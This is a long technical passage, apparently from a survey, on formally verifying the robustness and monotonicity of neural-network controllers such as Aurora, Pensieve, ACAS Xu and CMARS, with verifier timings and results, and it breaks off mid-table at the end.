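A ReLU is undecided if its weighted sum can be either positive or negative within the allowed perturbations. The ReLU in the worked policy is undecided only when ε is above 0.03. With k undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about a thousand for k = 10 and about a billion for k = 30. A network with Aurora's original hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons would have up to 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) cases if all its ReLUs were undecided.

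If ε is small enough that no ReLUs are undecided, the network is linear within the allowed range, and a single calculation gives the exact answer. As ε grows, more sums can cross zero and the bounds on later layers get looser, which makes even more ReLUs appear undecided.

Katz and colleagues measured this on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The times for three of the fixed inputs they tested were, in seconds:

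| Fixed input | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 57 | 609 | 24 (counterexample) | 239 (counterexample) | 135 (counterexample) |
| Point 3 | 1 | 53 | 99 | 436 | 863 |
| Point 5 | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

All the other results are proofs. At point 5, a tenfold increase in ε made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. At point 1, Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds but needed ten minutes to prove that there was none at 0.025, because a search can stop at the first counterexample but a proof has to rule out every case. The times for points 3 and 5 also differ by a factor of 17 at ε = 0.1, so a tester can't predict the time from the size of the network and ε alone.

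No known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argue that verification is NP-complete by turning logic puzzles into networks, so that a fast verifier would also solve every such puzzle fast. Manino and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Each variable in the puzzle must be 0 or 1, but a network's input can be any number in between, and the condition meant to exclude values such as 0.5 allows them. They replace it with x = ReLU(2x − 1), which holds only at 0 and 1 within that range, so verification is still NP-complete.

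### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

A single query determines only whether the robustness radius is above or below one ε, so the tester repeats the query at different values of ε, chosen by bisection (the binary search described earlier). Bisection works because a counterexample within one ε is also within every larger ε, so the results switch from proof to counterexample only once as ε increases.

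For the worked policy, suppose the tester already has a counterexample at ε = 0.1. The first four queries are:

| ε | Lowest output | Answer | The radius is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Proof | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| 0.075 | −0.325 | Counterexample | 0.05 and 0.075 |
| 0.0625 | −0.0875 | Counterexample | 0.05 and 0.0625 |
| 0.05625 | 0.031 | Proof | 0.05625 and 0.0625 |

Each query halves the interval, and three more queries make it narrower than 0.001, the precision that Dethise and colleagues use. A counterexample can speed this up. Suppose the query at 0.075 returns the counterexample (0.56, 0.56), where the output is −0.04. No feature has changed by more than 0.06, so the upper end drops to 0.06 rather than 0.075.

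The tester shouldn't treat a timeout as a counterexample. If the query at 0.05625 times out, the proven range still ends at 0.05 and the smallest known counterexample is still at 0.0625 or below. The tester should report both numbers. With an incomplete verifier, bisection finds only the largest ε that it can prove. For interval propagation, that is 0.0478, however many queries the tester runs.

A mixed-integer solver can also find the radius without bisection. The limits on each feature are linear in ε, so the tester can make ε a variable and let the solver minimise it over all counterexamples. But with bisection, the early queries already give a usable lower bound if a later one takes too long.

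### Which network the proof covers

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x rises, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A correct proof that the mathematical function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

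The same program can give different results on different machines, because libraries add numbers in different orders and rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). The usual file formats for networks don't record this order, so a verifier can't determine from the file exactly which calculation will run.

One could verify the program code instead. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single functions to whole networks, and 296 came from reinforcement learning tasks. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. Roughly one in five verdicts was therefore wrong, which is too many for a tool meant to provide certainty. The verifiers also couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Several had improved markedly after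 an earlier version of the benchmark came out, but software verifiers are still far from replacing tools such as Marabou.

Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex measures its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee that it's correct. Dethise and colleagues ran CPLEX with a precision of 10⁻⁸ and consider the error negligible.

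For a small controller, a safety margin removes most of this risk. The tester can ask the verifier to prove that the output stays above 0.001 instead of 0. If rounding then shifts the output by a few millionths, it will still be positive. This is a strong practical argument, but it becomes a formal proof only if someone also proves a limit on the rounding error of the code that runs.

The gap between the verified network and the deployed one is larger when their activation functions differ. For example, a proof about an Aurora network retrained with ReLU doesn't apply to the original, which uses the hyperbolic tangent. Dethise and colleagues had a similar problem with RL-Cache, a controller that decides which files a content delivery server should store. Its neurons use the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals x for positive x and, in its usual form, eˣ − 1 otherwise. They kept the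 trained weights but replaced ELU in the encoding with a shifted ReLU, max(x, −1). The two functions differ by up to 0.37, at x = −1. Dethise and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, though they found that the replacement generally didn't change the output. Using several straight pieces would approximate the curve more closely, but it would slow the search and still leave a small error.

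A verifier that uses linear bounds doesn't need to replace the hyperbolic tangent. It can enclose the function between two straight lines, just as CROWN encloses a ReLU, so every proof holds for the original function. However, the method is incomplete. Splitting the range never makes the curve exactly straight, so some queries may stay unresolved no matter how long the verifier runs.

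## Verified results at fixed inputs

In 2017, Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on a network from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, at five fixed inputs with perturbation sizes of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. The network scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and issues the one with the lowest score. Any change of advisory counts equally as a failure of robustness, whether from a weak left turn to a strong one or from left to right.

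| Fixed input | Largest size proved | Smallest size with a counterexample | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 |
| Point 2 | 0.1 | none found | about 7,400 |
| Point 3 | 0.1 | none found | 1,452 |
| Point 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 |
| Point 5 | 0.1 | none found | 20,462 |

The network is robust at all five inputs for ε = 0.025, but at only three for ε = 0.05. The smaller radii at points 1 and 4 could be due to a small lead over the second-best advisory or to a steep slope, and the radius alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Katz and colleagues expect robustness to differ between inputs and conclude that engineers will have to set an acceptable threshold for each input. That seems right for this system, because an input near the boundary between two sensible advisories should have a small radius.

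The 25 Reluplex queries took more than nine hours, and several were unnecessary. At point 1, the counterexample at 0.05 is also a counterexample at 0.075 and 0.1, so the queries at those two sizes, which took another 374 seconds, weren't needed. At point 5, the proof at 0.1 covers all the smaller sizes, whose queries took 5,902 seconds. A tester can't know in advance which end of the series to start from, but starting small is usually safer because it gives a usable lower bound early.

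### Pensieve at two inputs

Dethise and colleagues measured the robustness radius of Pensieve, the video controller, using the weights that its developers supplied. They chose two very different inputs. In the first, throughput is constant and the buffer is at its average level, so the right decision is clear. The second comes from the test data, and there Pensieve gives high probability to several bitrates. For each input they searched for the smallest ε that changes the most probable bitrate, to a precision of 0.001, with ε as a share of each feature's range. They also repeated the search with only some of the features free to change:

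| Features that may change | Clear case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 features | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| All throughputs and download times | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| All throughputs | 0.288 | 0.085 |
| Latest throughput and download time | 0.342 | 0.104 |
| Buffer, chunk sizes and chunks left | 0.329 | 0.135 |
| Buffer only | 0.335 | 0.140 |
| Previous bitrate | 0.331 | 0.056 |

If the buffer holds up to 60 seconds of video, an error in the buffer level alone would have to reach 20 seconds to change the decision in the clear case, and about 8 seconds in the uncertain one. No player measures its buffer level with an error that large. Throughput is harder to measure. If it ranges from 0 to 6 megabits per second, errors of about half a megabit per second in the eight readings are enough to change the decision in the uncertain case.

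The latest measurements matter far more than the older ones. In both cases, changing just the latest throughput and download time requires only 1.7 times the ε that changing them for all eight chunks in the history does. If all eight chunks had equal influence, it would require about eight times as much.

Perturbing the chunk sizes and the number of remaining chunks as well as the buffer barely lowers the required ε, from 0.335 to 0.329 in the clear case. These features have almost no influence on the decision at either input.

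If the network were linear around an input, the slopes of separate groups of features would add up, and so would the reciprocals of their radii. In the uncertain case, 1/0.062 + 1/0.135 is about 23.5, which gives a radius of 0.042 when both groups change together. This matches the radius measured when all features are perturbed. The previous bitrate doesn't affect the comparison because it can take only fixed values, and a change of 0.042 is too small to reach another one. In the clear case, the same calculation gives 0.124, but the measured radius is 0.081. The groups reinforce each other in this case, so a tester who perturbed them separately and combined the radii this way would overestimate the joint radius by about half.

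The figures for the previous bitrate are less reliable. Dethise and colleagues explain that the decision changes when this feature drops from 1850 to 300 kilobits per second in the clear case, and from 1850 to 1200 in the uncertain one. The first drop is 2.4 times as large as the second, or three times as large when counted in bitrate levels, but the reported ε is 5.9 times as large, so no single scaling of the feature fits both ε values.

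The search over all 25 features took 21 seconds in the clear case and 16 in the uncertain one, including every call to the solver. It was the fastest search even though it could change the most features, probably because it ended at a small ε, where fewer ReLUs are undecided. The slowest search, over throughputs and download times in the clear case, took 551 seconds. All seven searches together took about 19 minutes in the clear case and 6 minutes in the uncertain one.

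The deployed Pensieve chooses its bitrate at random, so its choice in the uncertain case would vary even without a perturbation. Crossing the boundary only makes one likely bitrate slightly more likely than another. The radius of 0.042 matters more for a version that always picks the most probable bitrate.

### Missing features

Dethise and colleagues also asked whether the decision stays the same if some features are missing or completely wrong. The chosen features may take any value in their valid ranges, while the others keep their original values. This test is much harsher than one with small perturbations, but it changes fewer features.

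| Features with arbitrary values | Clear case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| All throughputs | Can change | Can change |
| One throughput | Never changes | Can change |
| All download times | Timeout | Can change |
| Four latest download times | Never changes | Can change |
| Sizes of the next chunk | Never changes | Never changes |
| Previous bitrate | Can change | Can change |

Every completed query took between 7 and 13 seconds. The query that varied all download times in the clear case reached its one-hour limit without an answer. Dethise and colleagues then let only the four latest download times vary, and the solver proved within eight seconds that these can't change the decision. It is still unknown whether the older four, or combinations of old and recent ones, can change it.

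The two tables show that, in the clear case, no value of the latest download time can change the decision on its own, and neither can any value of one throughput, presumably the latest. Yet perturbing the latest throughput and download time together changes the decision at ε = 0.342. Testing one feature at a time would never find this, however large the perturbation. But the counterexample may be impossible in practice, because the solver did not require throughput and download time to be consistent with the chunk's size.

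The chunk-size result proves that Pensieve would make the same decision at both inputs even if the next chunk at 750 kilobits per second were as large as the one at 4300. This robustness may be undesirable, because real chunks vary in size and a player with little buffered video might do better to avoid an unusually large one.

### A map of the decisions

A radius gives the distance to the nearest boundary but not the boundary's shape. Dethise and colleagues drew the boundaries on a plane by varying two features, the buffer level and the throughput, and fixing the others at averages from the data. The solver listed every combination of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur on this plane, and each combination gives straight boundaries that can be calculated exactly. The map therefore includes even thin regions that sampling could miss.

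One map is for a previous bitrate of 300 kilobits per second and another is for 750. The boundary between choosing 300 and choosing 750 differs between the maps, and in the region between the two boundaries Pensieve keeps whichever bitrate it chose last. Outside this region, the previous bitrate doesn't affect the choice. For example, with 6 seconds of buffered video and a throughput below 1250 kilobits per second, Pensieve always chooses 300, which lets the buffer fill.

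Because of this region, a small radius does not necessarily mean that Pensieve flickers between 300 and 750. At the boundary on the first map, a tiny error in throughput can switch the decision from 300 to 750. But the second map applies to the next decision, and on that map the same point lies inside the region for 750, so another tiny error won't switch it back. A test at one fixed input counts the first switch as a failure and cannot show that a second error won't reverse it. However, the maps cover only two of the 25 features, and the regions could look different with another history.

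Earlier researchers had noticed that Pensieve rarely selects the bitrate of 1200 kilobits per second. Finally, Dethise and colleagues looked for inputs where 1200 is the most probable choice, under conditions that should favor it: a constant throughput of 1200, a previous bitrate of 1200 and an ordinary buffer level. No such input exists. They then relaxed the conditions and proved that 1200 is never the most probable bitrate if the last four throughputs were 1200, whatever the other features are. Among these inputs, any direct switch between 750 and 1850 skips a level, so it violates local robustness even with a tolerance of one level.

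### Checks at extreme network states

Verifiers can also check whether a decision is sensible, as long as someone can specify the right decision. The right decision is easiest to specify when network conditions are extremely good or extremely bad.

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) checked the released Pensieve network in two such states. In the good state, one chunk is left, the buffer is quite full, and all recent chunks arrived quickly at the highest bitrate, so the player should choose the highest bitrate again. In the bad state, the buffer is almost empty and recent chunks arrived slowly at the lowest bitrate, so the player should choose the lowest. Their verifier couldn't express the link between throughput, download time and chunk size, so they fixed the download times at 160 sets of values and gave the throughputs a realistic range for each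 set. The 160 queries for each state took about 100 minutes.

Pensieve failed in both states. In 55 of the counterexamples for the good state, it chose the lowest bitrate instead of the highest. It could still pass a local robustness test at the same inputs.

Kazak and colleagues also tested DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a cluster of computers. Some of its input values seem not to affect the decision and only help to visualise how busy the cluster is. With all other inputs fixed, certain settings of these values still led to bad decisions. A tester who perturbs only the features that ought to matter would miss this sensitivity.

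Eliyahu and colleagues extended this work in a tool called whiRL, which uses Marabou to check sequences of up to k decisions. For Aurora, their excellent network has latency gradients between −0.01 and 0.01, latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01, and no packet loss. Ten of the 30 features therefore have a fixed value, and the other 20 vary over ranges of 0.01 or 0.02. This is nearly a single fixed input with small perturbations around it, but the requirement concerns the direction of the decision. They checked four properties:

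| Network state | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Doesn't keep the same rate forever | No counterexample for k up to 10 |
| Excellent | Eventually raises the rate | Counterexample at k = 2 |
| Low latency, high loss | Lowers the rate at once | Counterexample at k = 1 |
| Low latency, high loss | Eventually lowers the rate | No counterexample for k up to 8, then timeouts |

In the second counterexample, Aurora keeps cutting its rate on a nearly perfect link until it reaches the minimum and stays there. In the third, at least half of the packets are lost and Aurora leaves its rate unchanged. The first three properties took seconds to check. The fourth took seconds for k up to 3, took hours for k = 7 and 8, and timed out after 24 hours at k = 9. The time grows because each extra decision adds another copy of the network to the query.

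These failures don't show that Aurora is sensitive, because a policy that always cut its rate by the same amount would also violate the second property. To show sensitivity, a verifier would have to find two nearby inputs with clearly different outputs.

For Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues required that a player not stream a whole short video at the lowest bitrate if every chunk arrives in less than its playing time of four seconds. They found a violation for every k from 2 to 8. The condition as stated is weaker than "excellent network" suggests, because a four-second chunk at 300 kilobits per second that takes 3.9 seconds to arrive implies a throughput of only 308 kilobits per second, at which the next bitrate up would stall the video. Eliyahu and colleagues say that the inputs in their counterexamples did warrant a higher bitrate, but anyone who reuses the property would need to check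 this each time.

Eliyahu and colleagues found no violation in the opposite case, where a slow network should eventually make the player choose the lowest bitrate. This is consistent with the failure that Kazak and colleagues found in their bad state, because their property requires the lowest bitrate immediately, while the later one allows some wrong decisions first. The neural networks also differ, since Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own deterministic version of Pensieve. They suspect that Pensieve is more reliable on slow networks because its reward penalises interruptions heavily.

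Longer training didn't fix the failures. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes. The two properties that held at the end already held after the first episode, and the other two never held.

### A standard set of queries

In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues later turned such checks into a benchmark for verifiers. They retrained Aurora and Pensieve in three sizes each, from about 600 to 4,100 parameters for Aurora and from 103,000 to 527,000 for Pensieve. The basic queries resemble those of whiRL. They check whether Aurora avoids lowering its rate in good conditions or raising it in bad ones, and whether Pensieve avoids choosing the worst bitrate when downloads go well or the best when they go badly. Other queries compare two inputs or follow several decisions in a row.

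Lin and colleagues ran ten cases of each query with a limit of 180 seconds per case. The average times for the basic queries were:

| Network | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, all sizes | 2.2–3.0 seconds | 0.02–0.1 seconds |
| Pensieve, small | 5.0–5.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Pensieve, medium and large | 6.0–6.3 seconds | Could not run |

Marabou was faster than α,β-CROWN on every Aurora and Pensieve network it could handle, despite running without a graphics processor. It couldn't run the larger Pensieve networks because it didn't support some of their operations. α,β-CROWN's times barely depend on Aurora's size, so most of those two or three seconds may be fixed startup time. Lin and colleagues conclude that larger networks take longer to verify, which holds between Aurora and Pensieve but not always among the Aurora networks. For one of the basic queries, the largest Aurora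 took 2.2 seconds and the smallest took 3.0.

The small Aurora network satisfied one basic query in all ten cases and violated another in all ten. Lin and colleagues warn against reading such a violation as a fault in the original controller, because they retrained the networks, and they describe many of the requirements as desirable but not strictly necessary. The benchmark is better evidence about verifiers than about controllers. It shows that a query of this kind on a network of Aurora's size now takes seconds at most, so verification time is no longer a good reason to check only one or two inputs.

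### From single inputs to a distribution

With many fixed inputs, the simplest summary is the share of inputs at which the policy is locally robust for a given ε. In the ACAS Xu results, this share is 100% at ε = 0.01 and 0.025, and 60% at the three larger values. Five inputs are far too few to estimate the share precisely. Even if they were a random sample, three robust inputs out of five would be compatible with a true share from about 15% to 95%.

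When a verifier times out at some inputs, the share of inputs at which the policy is robust is known only as a range. If the verifier proves robustness at 950 of 1,000 inputs, finds counterexamples at 10 and times out at 40, the policy is robust at between 95% and 99% of them. Dropping the timeouts and reporting 950 out of 960 would be misleading, because the queries that time out are often those where ε is close to the input's robustness radius.

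In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues object to reporting only the share of inputs that are robust at one ε (and, for image classifiers, correctly labelled). Someone has to choose ε before knowing which perturbations matter. The share also doesn't show how much perturbation each input tolerates, so two networks can have the same share at ε = 0.01 even if most inputs have a radius of 0.011 in one and 0.1 in the other. They propose finding the radius at every input and reporting the whole distribution. The share for any ε is then the fraction of inputs whose radius is at least ε.

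An average radius discards most of this information. Suppose one policy has a radius of 0.03 at all ten tested inputs, and another has a radius of 0.033 at nine inputs and 0.003 at the tenth. Both average 0.03. A measurement error of up to 0.01 cannot change the first policy's decision at any of these inputs, but it can change the second policy's decision at the tenth.

The problem is worse when the radii vary widely. Bosman and colleagues studied 12 networks that read handwritten digits, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. For 11 of the 12, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. The long tail of large values in such a distribution raises the average. If the median radius is 0.05 and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 1, the average is 0.082, yet about 5% of inputs have a radius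 below 0.01. A video player that received inputs in these proportions would make a decision on such an input about once every 74 seconds. A low percentile, such as the 1st or 5th, is therefore a more useful summary than the average.

The log-normal fit shouldn't be used to estimate how often very fragile inputs occur. With about 100 images per network, the 1st percentile depends on one or two of them, and a curve can fit the middle of the data well but be wrong at the lower end. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, but with samples of this size, the significance test would not detect a difference of up to about 20 percentage points in the share of inputs below some radius.

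Bosman and colleagues searched for each image's robustness radius among 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399. An ordinary binary search took an average of 12.7 queries and 2.7 hours per image. They reduced the time to 1.9 hours by running two queries at once with different values of ε and stopping one whenever the other's result also answered it. For 61 of the 2,301 combinations of network and image, timeouts or other failures left a gap between the largest ε proven robust and the smallest ε with a counterexample. They recorded the proven value in these cases, so the reported distribution errs toward smaller radii.

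The same analysis would take much less computing time for Pensieve. Dethise and colleagues needed an average of 19 seconds for a search over all features, so 1,000 fixed inputs would take about five hours at that rate. Some inputs would probably take much longer than the two they tested, but even with a few timeouts, the results would be far more informative than two radii.

A distribution of radii describes one trained network, and retraining can change which inputs are fragile. Bosman and colleagues found that an image with a large radius in one of their 12 networks usually had a large radius in the others too. This correlation was strong for training images and weaker for test images. Some images that one network misclassified after a small perturbation needed a considerably larger one in another network, and the counterexamples led to different wrong labels. Fragility therefore seems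 to depend partly on the input, for example when a digit is badly written, and partly on the network.

Training a network on deliberately perturbed images increased the radii in most cases but slowed verification, and most of the resulting distributions of radii were no longer log-normal. These results do not justify assuming any particular distribution for a controller, which has fewer inputs, no correct labels and different training.

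These comparisons don't isolate the effect of chance in training, because the 12 networks differ in more than the random seed that sets their initial weights. To measure that effect for Aurora, an engineer could train ten copies that differ only in the seed and find each copy's radius at the same 1,000 inputs. If the fragile inputs differ from copy to copy, choosing the copy with the largest 1st-percentile radius would be an easy improvement, although the engineer should confirm it on fresh inputs. If all ten copies are fragile at the same inputs, the cause is more likely to be the task, the features or the reward, and another training run probably won't help.

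## Verification over whole ranges of inputs

A proof at one fixed input covers only the box of inputs within ε of it. For the Aurora network with nine inputs and ε = 0.01, each side of that box is 0.02 long, so the box fills about 5 parts in 10¹⁶ of the input range. Covering the whole range with such boxes would take 50⁹ (about 2 × 10¹⁵) queries, which would run for six million years at a tenth of a second each.

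A tester therefore has to pick a few inputs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems with this: the results don't necessarily carry over to unchecked inputs, and someone must set an acceptable perturbation size for each input.

### Letting the input vary too

Region-wide robustness removes the choice of individual inputs. A policy has this property over a range X if

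|π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d for every x in X and every s with |sᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Verification over a whole range of inputs X checks that the local robustness formula holds for every x in X. X is usually a box that gives each feature a lower and an upper limit. A counterexample is now a pair of inputs, x and its perturbed version x + s.

The worked policy with a bend shows how much stronger this requirement is. At the fixed input (0.5, 0.5), its robustness radius for d = 0.1 is 0.033. If both features can take any value from 0 to 1, the largest ε that satisfies the formula is 0.1/19, or about 0.0053, because beyond the bend, for example at (0.6, 0.5), raising both features by ε lowers the output by 19ε. If X contains only inputs with x₁ up to 0.5, the limit is 0.033 again.

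No policy can satisfy the formula with d = 0 over a range where its decision changes, so the tester has to allow some change. Katz and colleagues require that, for any two inputs that are close enough, none of the network's scores differ by more than a set amount. This works well at decision boundaries because the scores vary continuously there. But it doesn't limit changes in the action, which matter most for a controller. A tiny change in two nearly equal logits can still switch the bitrate from 300 to 4300 kilobits per second. Limiting how many levels the action may change rules out such a jump.

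### Two copies of the policy

Zangooei and colleagues check region-wide properties with a tool called diffRL, which works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the policy network with the same weights.
2. Give one copy the input x, which can be anywhere in X, and the other copy x + s, where each sᵢ can be anywhere from −ε to ε.
3. List every pair of actions (i, j) that are too far apart.
4. For each pair, ask a verifier whether some x and s make i the largest logit at x and j the largest logit at x + s.

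A solution to any of these queries is a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none of them has a solution, the policy is robust over the whole range.

Pensieve has six bitrates, numbered here from 1 to 6. Zangooei and colleagues set d = 3 and forbid changes of three levels or more. The controller must therefore not switch from bitrate 1 to 4, 5 or 6, from 2 to 5 or 6, or from 3 to 6. The reverse switches are also forbidden, and each of the 12 forbidden switches needs one query. With m levels and a smallest forbidden change of k levels, there are (m − k)(m − k + 1) queries. CMARS needs 56 queries with 15 levels and k = 8, and 210 with 30 levels and k = 16. Each query has a time limit of ten minutes, so one verifier needs at most two hours for Pensieve and 35 hours for the larger CMARS.

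Splitting the problem into pairs of actions does not miss any violations. In any violation, the policy chooses some action i at x and some action j at x + s. That pair is on the list, so its query has a solution. Conversely, every solution to a query is a violation, except possibly when logits are tied. The queries allow ties, so the tester should confirm each counterexample by running the policy on both inputs.

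Half of the robustness queries are almost redundant. If x and x + s give bitrates 1 and 4, swapping the inputs gives 4 and 1 with a perturbation of the same size. The swap can fail only if x + s lies outside X, which the formula permits. For example, an acknowledgment ratio of 0.995 could become 1.005, although a sender can't receive acknowledgments for more packets than it sent. Requiring both inputs to lie in X would exclude such cases and reduce Pensieve's 12 queries to six.

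In an earlier version of the method, which used a single query, Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba (2023, *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*) encoded argmax in a mixed-integer program. One indicator variable per action marked the largest logit, and the solver compared the positions of the two marked actions. The interfaces of specialised verifiers such as Marabou didn't accept the integer variables this required, which left only the general solver Gurobi. Gurobi took 0.87 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but hours for wider layers. A query that fixes both actions contains only linear inequalities between logits, which specialised verifiers accept.

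### Why two copies cost more

In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but region-wide robustness only for networks with a few dozen. One reason is that a region-wide query contains two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The larger of the two Pensieve networks that Zangooei and colleagues tested has 896 ReLUs, so a region-wide query about it contains 1,792.

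The wide range of x also leaves more ReLUs undecided. In the worked policy, if x₁ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the ReLU is undecided in both copies however small ε is.

The verifier must also track how the copies are related. Over the full range, the worked policy's output runs from −8.4 to 1.06. Bounding each copy separately would therefore allow a difference of 9.46 between them, even at ε = 0.01, where the true maximum is 0.19. Bounding the difference between matching neurons in the two copies works much better. When a ReLU's input changes, its output changes in the same direction by at most the same amount. The worked policy's output can therefore change by at most 2ε + ε + 20ε = 23ε, or 0.23 at ε = 0.01.

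This bound is still too high because it lets x₁ fall in one term while the ReLU that depends on x₁ rises. The verifier can rule out this combination by treating a rise and a fall in x₁ as separate cases, which gives the exact value of 19ε.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, apply splits of this kind throughout a network in a verifier called SABRE. They tested it on 230 region-wide problems about the aircraft system ACAS Xu, with ε = 0.1 and seven minutes per problem. An existing method without splitting solved 42. SABRE solved another 67, while two versions that split on individual ReLUs solved only another 12 and 9. (On a set of small photographs, splitting on individual ReLUs did slightly better than SABRE.)

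More than half of the ACAS Xu problems remained unsolved, although these networks have only five inputs and about 300 ReLUs. SABRE's bounds are also approximate, so a counterexample it proposes can be a false alarm. SABRE checks for this by running the network on both inputs.

### Robustness and monotonicity

Zangooei and colleagues also use diffRL to check monotonicity, which requires the action to move in the expected direction. For example, a higher measured throughput should not lead to a lower bitrate. Robustness limits how much the action can change when any of the features move in either direction, while monotonicity covers only chosen features moving in one direction and limits only changes in the wrong direction. A player that jumps from 300 to 4300 kilobits per second after a tiny rise in throughput therefore violates robustness but not monotonicity. With the same ε and tolerance,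 every counterexample to monotonicity is also a counterexample to robustness, so a proof of robustness also proves monotonicity.

### Pensieve over 60% to 100% of each range

Zangooei and colleagues trained Pensieve networks with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters and checked them at several stages of training, always with ε = 0.01. They varied the share of each feature's range that x could cover. A share of 60% leaves out the lowest and highest fifths. Marabou didn't support the way Pensieve's network divides up its inputs, so they used Gurobi and α,β-CROWN.

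The two verifiers settled most queries at 60% to 80% of each range, but many queries timed out at 100%. Results varied considerably between training stages. At 80%, for instance, the verifiers left eight of the 12 robustness queries unanswered for one network at one stage.

For the monotonicity property for throughput, the smaller network left about 45% fewer queries unanswered than the larger one. The two networks earned almost the same reward, which suggests that engineers can make a controller easier to verify with little loss of performance. The smaller network had no clear advantage for robustness, however. Based on the counts that Zangooei and colleagues report, about two thirds of the robustness queries at 100% appear to have timed out for both networks.

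Using both verifiers helped a lot, because one often settled a throughput query on which the other timed out. This happened for about 60% of the settled queries on the larger network and about 35% on the smaller one.

Further training of the larger network generally reduced violations of the throughput property, but it also allowed some switches that the verifiers had earlier proved impossible. Engineers therefore have to repeat the verification whenever they retrain a controller.

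After a timeout, a tester can divide X into smaller parts and verify each separately, which Katz and colleagues also suggest as a way to use several computers at once. This can produce proofs for most of the range. Their definition requires both inputs to lie in the same part, so neighboring parts need to overlap by at least ε to cover pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a dividing line. The formula behind diffRL doesn't need this overlap because x + s can lie outside the part that contains x.

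### Aurora and the sign of the mean

Aurora has a single continuous output, so diffRL doesn't need a list of action pairs. Zangooei and colleagues compare the means that the two copies produce. They count a violation if a perturbation takes the mean from at least μ to at most −μ, or the reverse. They set μ to 0.25, half the standard deviation σ with which Aurora samples its actions.

They justify this threshold by the chance that the sampled action changes sign. Their formula gives 48%, not the 40% they state; a 40% chance would correspond to a μ of about 0.17. The error doesn't affect the verification, because the verifiers use only the means. In general, the probability is Φ(μ/σ)², where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To make reversals occur with probability Q, an engineer can set μ = σΦ⁻¹(√Q), which gives 0.82 for a probability of 90%.

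This property differs from region-wide robustness with d = 0.5. A drop in the mean from 1.0 to 0.3 is larger than d but doesn't violate this property, because the mean stays positive. The paper also describes the property as a limit of 2μ on the difference between the means, which the same drop would violate. The stated aim is to detect reversals, so the version based on signs is presumably the intended one.

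With inputs covering 70% of each feature's range, Gurobi, Marabou and α,β-CROWN all proved that no perturbation up to 0.01 causes such a reversal. Over the full ranges, Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out, and Gurobi found a counterexample. Two monotonicity properties, one for acknowledgments and one for latency, gave the same results, but their proofs at 70% add no information because they follow from the robustness proof.

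### How much of the input range 70% covers

Seventy percent sounds like most of the range, but the restriction applies to each of the nine features separately. The proven box contains

0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% of the volume. To cover half of the volume, x would have to include 93% of each feature's range. The problem gets worse with more features. For Pensieve, 80% of each of the 25 ranges is about 0.4% of the volume. Even so, Aurora's 4% is about 80 trillion times the volume of the box around one fixed input at ε = 0.01.

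Volume is also a poor guide to how many real inputs a proof covers, because a working controller's inputs aren't spread evenly over the range. A share of 70% leaves out the lowest and highest 15%. If the acknowledgment ratio's range runs from 0 to 1, the proof covers only inputs with a ratio between 0.15 and 0.85 in all three monitor intervals, so at least 15% of packets went unacknowledged each time. On a healthy link, almost all packets arrive and the latency ratio is close to its minimum of 1. Both features would be near the ends of their ranges, outside the proven box. The proof for 70% may therefore exclude most of the inputs that Aurora normally receives.

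A tester would do better to choose separate limits for each feature, such as 0.9 to 1 for the acknowledgment ratio, and to report what share of recorded inputs falls within them. A range chosen this way might cover far more of the controller's actual decisions despite having a smaller volume.

Given the proof at 70%, at least one feature of x, the counterexample at 100%, must lie in the top or bottom 15% of its range. For Aurora, that could mean a very congested link or a nearly perfect one.

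### CMARS and the jump from 3 to 29 units

Zangooei and colleagues checked four CMARS networks with ε = 0.01. The table gives the robustness results of whichever verifier settled the most queries for each network:

| Network | Queries | Proved impossible | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers, 15 levels (Gurobi) | 56 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 hidden layers, 30 levels (Gurobi) | 210 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
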